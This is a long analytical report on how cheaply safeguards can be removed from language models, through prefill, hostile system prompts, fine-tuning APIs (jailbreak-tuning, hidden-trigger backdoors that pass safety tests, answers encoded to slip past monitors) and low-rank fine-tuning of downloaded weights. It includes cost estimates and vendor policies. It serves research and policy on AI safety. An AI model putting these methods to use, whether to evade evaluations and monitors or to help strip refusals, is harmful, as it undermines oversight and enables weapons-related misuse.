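Even after that proposal, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that most safety training still concentrated on the start of the reply. In a test described in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), refusal rates fell to between 0% and 15% as harmful prefills grew to 2,500 tokens. Inserting the marker that opens a new model turn restored refusals to at least 90%, which suggests that the model could still recognise the harm but nothing triggered a reassessment. This defence suits a vendor that hosts the model, since an attacker with a private copy would leave the marker out. An attacker who supplies a 2,500-token prefill must already have a long harmful text, so shorter prefills are a better test of what the attack adds.

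### Prefill on 50 open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefill on open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each kind had five versions, so an attacker with the full set had 115 attempts at each request. An answer counted as a success only if two automated graders both judged it strongly helpful.

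Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a model with weak safeguards. When the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Other recent models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, refused far more consistently. With the full set of prefills, the success rate approached 100% on nearly all the recent models and reached 75% on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

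The wording of the prefill made a large difference to the success rate. A generic expression of agreement succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across six recent models, even with five versions to try. Naming the subject of the request raised the average to 47.1%, and the best kind of prefill reached 73.7%.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them another chance to refuse. When the attack prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the full set of generic prefills succeeded on only 25% of requests. Making the model skip its reasoning raised the success rate to at least 99%, but damaged its abilities. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill.

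A prefill tailored to gpt-oss-120b avoided most of that damage. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, produced longer answers and lowered the model's mathematics score by only 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues wrote it without extensive refinement, so a moderately skilled attacker could probably write a similar one. Qwen3-Next lost little or no mathematical ability under most prefills.

Several other models put detailed harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successes, which is reasonable for a private copy because its owner can read everything the model writes. It would be less reasonable for Fable 5, because Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that the API never returns the model's raw reasoning.

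Prefill worked about as often as using copies of the models with refusals already removed by weight editing. The method whose answers were rated better varied by model. Another AI system rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the edited copies' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of comparisons for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. The requests mostly called for general knowledge, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the success rates may not carry over to difficult technical work.

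### Protection against fine-tuning does not stop prefill

Some researchers build open models to withstand harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes what happens when the attacker skips training altogether. The study covers three open-weight models:

| Model | Special protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None |
| SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct | Safety pretraining, which builds safety into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards |
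| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | A "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model's abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm |

One attack combined a hostile system prompt with a prefill. Another suppressed refusal in the model's internal activity. These attacks substantially increased harmful responses, and the special protections remained brittle against such methods that required fewer resources.

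The self-destructive safeguard is probably vulnerable to a prefill because it reacts to changes in the weights, and a prefill makes none. Safety pretraining does not depend on such a trigger, so its weakness is more discouraging for developers who hope to build safety in from the start. However, both protected models are very small, and the results may not apply to larger ones with the same protection. The first attack also combined the system prompt with a prefill, so it is unclear which contributed more.

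The paper recommends testing open models before release against changes to prompts, internal activity and weights. A developer who tests only against fine-tuning could build an elaborate protection that an attacker bypasses with a paragraph of text.

### What vendors allow in late 2026

Custom system prompts remain a standard feature of commercial APIs, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic also lets customers of several recent Claude models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, add system messages partway through a conversation.

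According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 get an error if they edit the system prompt or an earlier message and then send back reasoning that the model produced before the edit. The same rule covers newer accounts on four other models. It is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Customers can still use a hostile system prompt if they write it at the start, or if they edit the conversation and leave out the old reasoning.

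Anthropic has been removing prefill from newer Claude models. It released Opus 4.6 without the feature in February 2026, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have returned an error for prefilled replies since their launch in June. A prefill can also cause an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic gave no reason in the release notes. Safety is a plausible one, since Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers could exploit Claude's prefill feature, and Anthropic assessed Opus 4's susceptibility to such attacks in 2025. The design of newer models may also have contributed, because Fable 5 always reasons before it answers.

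As of 2025, OpenAI's chat API had no true prefill. It treated a model message at the end of the input as a finished turn instead of continuing it. DeepSeek's API let FAR.AI's researchers write the start of a reply in 2026, and Struppek and colleagues note that several other providers support prefill. An attacker who wants to use prefill therefore has to choose a vendor that still offers it or run an open-weight model.

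### The cost on rented and self-hosted models

On a rented model, the API charges are small. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An attempt with 1,000 input tokens and a 1,754-token answer, the average length of gpt-oss's harmful answers to generic prefills, would cost about 4 cents, plus the charge for any reasoning tokens. At that rate, 115 attempts would cost about $4.50.

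Labour costs more. FAR.AI spent 45 minutes developing a system-prompt attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would cost $150 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier for expert work. It spent 150 minutes developing an attack that also used a prefill, which would cost $500. Copying either attack would cost far less.

Those figures do not apply to Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, where the attacker must also get past classifiers and risks losing the account. Since October, Anthropic has let companies that resell access identify their individual customers, so it can ban one abuser without cutting off the whole company. For these models, a hostile system prompt is best seen as one part of a jailbreak, and the full attack still takes the skilled work priced in the previous section.

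On a self-hosted model, the attacker needs no vendor's permission, and a prefill takes very little code. The main expense is hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, needs about 18 GB of memory for its weights, which a high-end consumer graphics card can hold. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Five 80 GB data-centre chips could hold it, and renting them would cost $15 an hour if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

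The attacker's hardware costs are the same as an honest user's would be for the same model. The attack adds only the time needed to write a system prompt and a prefill, or almost nothing if the attacker copies them. The attacker has to supply both with every request, but a short program can do that automatically.

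## Fine-tuning through a vendor's API

Unlike a hostile system prompt or prefill, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the attacker needs to do it only once. Several AI companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, mainly to businesses that want a model to do a narrow task well or to write in a particular style. The vendor keeps the weights, so it has several chances to stop an attack.

### How the service works

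The customer uploads a file of example conversations. Each contains a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and the reply *a* that the model should learn to give. Starting from the original weights θ, the vendor's software looks for a change Δθ that makes those replies as probable as possible, by minimising

Σ −log P(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

over all the examples. A reply that the model would already give adds little to this sum. A harmful reply that it would normally refuse to give adds a lot, so a few such examples can push the weights strongly away from refusal. Vendors often leave the shared model as it is and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which they load when that customer sends a request.

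| Stage | What the customer does | How the vendor can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Opens an account | Check who the customer is, or limit the service to established customers |
| Upload | Submits the examples | Screen them, then reject the file or delete the bad ones |
| Training | Chooses a few settings | Restrict the settings and mix in examples of refusals |
| Before release | Waits | Test the tuned model with harmful requests and withhold it if it fails |
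| Use | Sends requests | Run classifiers on requests and replies, and look for patterns across many of them |
| After abuse | | Ban the account and delete the model |

Microsoft described two of these checks in its 2025 instructions for customers of its Azure cloud service. It screened training data during upload and tested each tuned model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it. If the data failed, the customer got a message naming the kinds of harm detected and paid nothing for the job. A rejected attacker therefore loses little money and learns roughly what to change, and the main risk is losing the account.

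### Ten examples for under 20 cents

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, and researchers soon showed that a few examples could undo the model's refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained it on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 training examples instead of ten, the share was only slightly higher, at 91.8%.

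OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 examples. The company's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the examples, it gave all 100 the worst rating, so a much stricter filter was already possible.

The next attack used ten training examples that contained nothing harmful and taught the model only that it was completely obedient. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, so stricter filtering would not have stopped the attack. After training, 87.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst harmfulness rating, up from none before.

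Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data was not designed as an attack. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and the rate of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on a similar collection raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The researchers suggest that the model may forget some of its refusal training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among the most affected. A company that fine-tunes a homework helper for schools could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

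The researchers also tried adding examples of refusals to the training data, as a vendor could do with every customer's file:

| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Worst-rated answers before training | After training | After training with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 refusals) |
| 10 harmless examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 refusals) |
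| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 refusals) |

Adding refusals helped in every case but never restored the original level of safety. With Alpaca, doubling the number of refusals to 1,000 did not improve safety further.

Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, argued in a policy brief on these results that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The comparison was fair for the service OpenAI ran in 2023, which let plainly harmful training data through. It is less fair for a service that uses all the checks in the first table, because nobody can impose those checks on a downloaded model.

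### Jailbreak-tuning

By 2025 some vendors had stronger screening. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested what it could stop. The team, led by FAR.AI, attacked the strongest models that three companies then offered for tuning:

| Developer | Models | Screening of training data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a mini version of each, and GPT-4 | Yes |
| Anthropic, through Amazon's Bedrock service | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |
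| Google, through its Vertex AI service | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | No |

The method combines fine-tuning with a prompt jailbreak. The attacker includes the jailbreak in each harmful training example and adds it to requests after training. The model learns to be especially susceptible to the jailbreak, even if it has little effect without fine-tuning.

To get past the screening, the researchers hid 100 harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones, so that the harmful ones made up about 2% of the file. Amazon's screening rejected the kind of harmless examples that had worked at OpenAI, but accepted a different kind. Google didn't require this dilution, but the researchers used the same 2% for its models to keep the results comparable. When they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on harmful examples alone, its harmfulness score was about 50 percentage points higher than with the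 2% mix.

Murphy and colleagues graded the answers on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on harmful examples without a jailbreak. Adding an innocent-looking instruction about writing style to the examples raised its score to 0.7 or more. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning brought every model close to the maximum score. Six well-known jailbreaks used without training scored below 0.6 on every model.

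*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report from the same project, gives refusal figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, all three refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, they seldom refused, and all scored over 80%.

The tuned models also kept most of their general ability where the researchers measured it. On a broad exam of academic knowledge, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, got worse after every kind of fine-tuning in the study, not just jailbreak-tuning. The exam scores are weak evidence of whether the harmful answers were correct.

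A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours, nearly all of it waiting. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 took only ten minutes of a researcher's time and less than an hour in total. These figures are for reusing the method and exclude the work of inventing it.

Fine-tuning removes the refusals inside a closed model but does not affect the classifiers around it. A vendor with an effective filter on replies could therefore block most of what an attacker's tuned model writes, even if the model never refuses. *Illusory Safety* itself notes that a simple filter of this kind would have stopped these attacks, so the vendors in the study evidently had no effective one on their tuned models. Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any tunable model also releases its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to help with anything, which goes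 too far for closed models.

### The limits of checking one item at a time

Software that screens training data or filters replies usually checks one example or one exchange at a time for harm. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that no check of this kind can be sufficient.

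The argument rests on two assumptions. Vendors have to allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, since a moderator may need a threatening message classified and a court may need one translated. Models also vary their harmless replies, for example by wording the same verdict differently.

A model can reply to the same request in several ways, and an attacker can use that variation as a code. Suppose a request contains a dangerous multiple-choice question but asks only for something innocent, and the model has four common ways of replying. The attacker assigns one reply to each answer option, then trains the model to choose the reply that matches the correct answer. Anyone without the key sees an innocent request and a reply that the original model could easily have given. A filter that blocked this exchange would also block the same exchange when it had no hidden meaning.

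Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with questions about homemade explosives and copyright violation. They built two versions of the attack and trained GPT-4o on 1,035 examples for each. The data passed OpenAI's screening. With both versions, the fine-tuned models correctly answered 98.4% of new questions about explosives and 100% of those about copyright. Guessing would average 25% on either topic.

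The researchers then added two monitors, one to detect policy violations and the other to detect anything suspicious. The better version of the attack still got 96.7% and 100% of answers through, and the other got 82.0% and 87.2%. Two older attacks, which Danny Halawi and colleagues devised in 2024, got only 16% to 34% of answers past the same monitors. These attacks train the model to communicate in a cipher or a simple hidden code, which a monitor can flag as suspicious even without decoding it. A stronger monitoring model could often decode the attacker's messages.

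One version of the new attack also worked when the training data contained no harmful text. The model learned the code from general-knowledge questions and then applied it to dangerous ones. As a result, 78.7% of explosives answers and 71.8% of copyright answers got past the monitors.

The logic is sound, but the practical threat is smaller than these percentages suggest. A reply chosen from *k* possibilities carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a reply chosen from four carries at most two bits, enough to pick one option from a list the attacker already has. Davies and colleagues describe how a model could spell out a free answer one letter at a time, but they did not test this. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, so it would take about 3,000 requests, and the model would have to get each one right. The experiment also used questions on which several models had already agreed on the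 answer, so it does not show that the code would work for difficult problems. Davies and colleagues themselves say that this is probably not the most practical attack.

A vendor could also block harmful text even when it appears inside a harmless request. Even the version of the attack with clean training data requires the attacker to eventually include the dangerous question in a request, so a classifier that blocked every request containing, say, detailed questions about biological weapons would stop the attack in that domain. Translators and moderators would lose a legitimate use of the model, a kind of loss Anthropic already accepts with Fable 5's broad blocking.

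### Auditing, testing and vetting

A vendor can respond by examining the training file as a whole. This should work fairly well against jailbreak-tuning, because the harmful examples are in the file and a good judge can recognise them. But the vendor must decide how many to tolerate. In 2025 OpenAI rejected a file if it had "too many examples" that broke its rules, which implies that it accepted files with a few. A vendor that tolerated none would turn away many honest customers, since a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 examples in a harmless file of 5,000.

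Deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest would be a better policy. An honest customer would lose only 1% of the data. An attacker would keep only the harmful examples the filter missed, but those could still be enough to remove the model's safeguards. A filter that caught 90 of 100 harmful examples would leave ten, and Murphy and colleagues found that ten among 5,000 could almost entirely remove refusals from small open models under some training settings. On a closed API, the vendor can restrict those settings.

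Auditing the file is harder when every example is innocent. The auditor has to notice that the wording of each reply depends on the answer to a question the reply appears to ignore. Davies and colleagues made this pattern less obvious by giving each answer nine possible wordings instead of one, and GPT-4o mini learned the longer code with little loss of accuracy. They did not test an audit against this code, so how well one would work is unknown. Large files are also harder to audit, and in December 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples in a single file.

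A vendor can test the tuned model instead of reading the training data, but an attacker can train a model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that included a secret trigger phrase and 100 refusals of harmful requests without the phrase. In an ordinary safety test, the tuned model looked almost as safe as the original, with 4.2% of its answers getting the worst rating. When the trigger was added, the rate rose to 63.3%. Training on the same number of harmful examples without a trigger had produced a rate of 91.8%, so hiding the attack made it somewhat less effective.

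By that test, the sabotaged model was also much safer than the one tuned on Alpaca, which scored 31.8%. A pass mark strict enough to protect the public from careless tuning would therefore reject many honest customers' models and still accept this attacker's. False alarms also happen in practice. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes a GPT-4.1 mini model for planning data analysis that failed OpenAI's safety tests, although a model trained earlier on the same data had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

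Filtering the tuned model's output is a stronger defence against a hidden trigger, because the harmful answer appears in plain text once the attacker uses the trigger. To avoid the filter, the attacker has to encode the answer, and the codes that are hardest to spot carry very little information per reply. The attacker therefore needs many repetitive replies, which a vendor could detect by looking across requests.

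Vetting customers can keep attackers out even when a vendor cannot recognise an attack. A company that tunes models only for established businesses denies the service to somebody with a new account and $50. Vetting offers less protection against an employee of an approved business or someone who has stolen its password, and it excludes small developers who have no track record. OpenAI came closest to this policy in 2026, but only as part of closing its fine-tuning service.

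### Who still sells fine-tuning

In May 2026 OpenAI emailed customers to say it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform" (quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*). From 7 May, organisations that had never tuned a model could not start. Since 2 July, customers have also been unable to start new jobs unless they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job, according to OpenAI's published timeline, which gives no reason for the closure.

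OpenAI's newest models were not part of the service. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote in May that only versions of GPT-4.1 could be tuned on example replies, and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all their tuned versions on 14 January 2027, so a version tuned on the last possible day will be available for about a week.

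Google, by contrast, has been adding models that customers can tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced in October that tuning on example replies was generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. The notes also list several new Gemini 4 models in those two months, but no tuning for any of them, so customers can tune Google's faster, cheaper models but apparently not its best ones.

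Google's checks are less clear. Murphy and colleagues found no screening of training data on its service in 2025, and the announcements of October and November 2026 mention none. Google does require approval for the versions of Gemini 4 with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, but the notes describe no such requirement for tuning. On 11 November, Google gave companies that resell Gemini a way to identify individual users, as Anthropic had done in October, but this helps only after abuse has happened.

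Google also offers reinforcement learning on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite through a beta version of its API. The customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training file contains no target replies for the vendor to inspect. A harmful purpose could lie entirely in the scoring, which may be a piece of code or another model's judgement, so the vendor would have to check the scoring too. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains the scoring, the pricing and how customers use the finished model, but describes no safety check. The attacks of 2023 and 2025 all relied on example replies, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to reinforcement learning.

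The only Anthropic model in the 2025 study was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It is unclear whether Amazon still sells fine-tuning for it. The status of Microsoft's service is also unclear, because its published checks date from 2025 and OpenAI's timeline covers only OpenAI's own platform.

The $50 attack of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do today. OpenAI does not let anyone start fine-tuning unless they have recently been a fine-tuning customer. Google may still let a newcomer tune a Flash model, but it is unclear whether jailbreak-tuning would work on the current Flash models or whether Google would block the tuned model's answers.

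## Fine-tuning downloaded weights

Every check on a fine-tuning service depends on the vendor running the training, so none applies to an attacker who downloads the weights and runs the training independently. This attacker does not need to hide harmful examples among harmless ones. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, notes that the attacker controls the training data, the objective, the method of updating the weights and the number of updates.

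A failed run on a private copy wastes only some computing time. The attacker can test the result, change the training and start again from the original file as often as they like.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out in West Point's counterterrorism journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), that a private copy of a model involves no account, no logging and no provider who could withdraw access. This is fully true only on the attacker's own hardware, because someone who rents chips has an account with a cloud company. Hadley wants these companies to investigate customers who make large-scale use of models stripped of their safeguards.

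The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues note that an attack that works on a released version will therefore keep working indefinitely. Releasing a safer successor helps only to the extent that attackers want the new model's abilities.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models it had tested. But it added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, but says many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to do so. It also warns that attackers may be able to study an open model for flaws that similar closed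 models share.

### Why a small set of added weights is enough

Training a whole model takes far more memory than running it. For each weight, the training software usually stores the weight, the correction computed from the latest examples, and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB to run at two bytes per weight. Training all of it takes about 128 GB, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Consumer graphics cards have far less memory than that.

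Low-rank adaptation, the most common way to make an adapter, avoids this by training only a small correction to the original weights. Much of a language model consists of large square grids of numbers, or matrices. If *W* is one of these, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted version is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but training has to find only 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works this out for a matrix with 4,096 rows and an *r* of 16. The full matrix has 16.8 million weights, and the correction has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

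The software needs to store corrections and running averages only for those 131,000 values. It can also compress the original weights, because they no longer change. An individual can therefore fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

A small correction can change each matrix in only a few ways, but this matters little for most fine-tuning. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* cites research suggesting that fine-tuning even a 175-billion-parameter model for a task may need fewer than 10,000 independent adjustments. The method is particularly well suited to removing refusals, because the attacker wants to change how the model responds to a request it can already interpret.

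### Badllama 3 and the price in 2024

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2023 researchers spent under $200 on computing to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, then one of the largest open chat models. According to Hadley, the model refused only about 1% of requests afterwards.

The price of this attack fell sharply within a year. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards from Meta's next generation of models by fine-tuning them on a single data-centre chip. Volkov works at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems.

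| Model | Time with the standard method | Cost | Time with newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | 1 minute |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | 30 minutes |

The price fell about 80-fold if both 70B figures were close to their upper limits. Better software explains much of the drop. Compression shrank the frozen weights to a quarter of their size, and scheduling the chip's work more efficiently cut training time by a factor of eight. Volkov also removed the 8B model's safeguards in 30 minutes on a free cloud service.

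To measure success, Volkov used HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests on subjects ranging from chemical weapons to misinformation. Another AI model judged whether each answer did what the request asked. The main result covers only HarmBench's standard requests, which exclude those that come with background text or ask for copyrighted material. The stripped models answered these about as often as models attacked with the best prompt jailbreaks in HarmBench's own comparison. To measure how much ability the models kept, Volkov used shortened versions of well-known multiple-choice exams and found very little loss.

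Neither test shows whether the harmful answers were useful, as Volkov acknowledges. He says they looked "reasonably good to the naked eye" and leaves a proper comparison of their quality for a later version of the paper.

The prices also leave out the cost of the training data. Volkov used two private collections from earlier Badllama projects, one with about 18,000 rough question-and-answer pairs and one with about 5,000 better ones. At a minute per pair, writing the 5,000 would have taken 83 hours and cost far more than the chip. Later work suggests that an attacker could manage with a tiny fraction of that data, so the omission matters less than it seems.

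The attack produces an adapter of less than 100 MB, under a thousandth of the size of the 70B model, which takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Anyone who has the same model can download the adapter, attach it and get a model that no longer refuses. This requires no training data, training hardware or understanding of how the attack works, and little beyond what it takes to run the model.

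Users of a popular model seldom have to wait long for someone else to remove its safeguards. Volkov notes that a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals appeared online 20 days after Meta released the original. Hadley's organisation included two such versions of open models in a test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The test used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so these rates are what a person gets just by downloading the file and asking.

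### How much danger the refusals were hiding

The danger of a model stripped of its safeguards is limited by what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, combines loss of safeguards and knowledge in a single score. The researchers first measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. They recorded the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so that refusals would not affect the result.

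They then measured willingness with openly dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and used the StrongREJECT grader to decide whether the model complied. The score is

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is a model's score after its safeguards are removed minus its score before. To remove the safeguards, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a set about a hundredth the size of Volkov's smaller collection.

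For the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions was 85% both before and after fine-tuning. Compliance rose from 3% to 80%. The score was therefore 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 before and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 after, which gives a gap of 0.65. The same calculation for the other sizes gives the following results:

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score before | Score after | Gap |
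|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% (67% after) | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

A developer who tested only the original models would find the 405B version about as safe as the 1B version. After fine-tuning, the 405B version scores about twice as high as the 1B version. About half of that difference comes from the larger model's greater knowledge, and the rest comes from the same 51 examples making it more compliant.

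The scores probably understate the difference in knowledge, because a model that guessed at random would get 25% of four-option questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is 43% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, and the largest model's score after fine-tuning is 2.6 times the smallest model's instead of twice.

The gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning can be misleading. It dips at 70B because the original model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the model is safer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which the team also tested, show the problem more clearly. In biology, their gap grew from 0.41 at 7B to 0.60 at 72B, but the score after fine-tuning rose only from 0.74 to 0.77. Most of the growth came from better refusals in the larger original model. The score after fine-tuning is more useful for deciding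 whether to release the weights.

Fine-tuning did some damage that the multiple-choice questions missed. When another AI model rated the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the 1B model's average rating fell from 80% to 58%, even though its accuracy on the biology questions had not changed. The 405B model's average fell from 97% to 92%. Volkov's exams were also multiple-choice, so they could have missed a similar loss in Llama 3. The attack may do less damage to larger, more capable models.

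Harmless data weakened refusals here, as it had in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained the 405B model on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests. Its compliance with dangerous biology questions still rose from 3% to 77%.

The score is still a rough proxy because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open-ended questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones. The researchers warn that it will be too high if the dangerous questions are harder. On the other hand, the attack was simple. The team's shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), lists jailbreak-tuning, a stronger method, among the methods the toolkit does not yet include.

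### Prices for larger models in 2026

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) made adapters that weaken refusals as a tool for their research in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. The adapters cost about $9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and $25 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, probably cost less because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

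Both prices are higher than Volkov's $2.50 for a 70B model in 2024, although he had expected costs to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025. The higher prices don't show that safeguards have become harder to remove, because Volkov sought the lowest possible price, while Burzyński and colleagues needed a working adapter for another purpose and had little reason to save a few dollars.

The largest open-weight models are much bigger than Llama 3 70B. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many. Hadley wrote that month that nobody outside the developers knew whether the newest models of this size would resist the removal of their safeguards. He added that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

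Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 GB of memory, or eighteen 80 GB chips. Training needs extra memory for intermediate results, so this rough estimate assumes the attacker rents 36 chips at $3 an hour each. A ten-hour attempt would cost about $1,080, and five attempts about $5,400. A specialist who spent a week getting the software to work across all the chips would cost another $8,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. The total, about $13,400, is thousands of times Volkov's price but within reach of a small company or a well-funded criminal group. The estimate also assumes that fine-tuning works as well on Kimi K3 as it did on smaller models, which is likely but unproven.

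Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". One group with enough hardware could remove the safeguards from a large model and sell access to it from a country that doesn't object. Its customers would need only an account, as with a closed API, but nobody would be trying to stop misuse.

Some downloaded models have few safeguards to remove for certain uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models it was compared with. Removing the safeguards from a model like this therefore costs nothing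 for some requests and a modest sum for others.

### Removing refusals does not add ability

A model that is willing to help an attacker is of limited use if it lacks the skill. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed none of 41 full exploits, while the most capable models completed 20. According to Hadley's article, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

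Refusals don't explain the difference, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Those attempts failed, and an adapter that removed every remaining refusal would not fix that.

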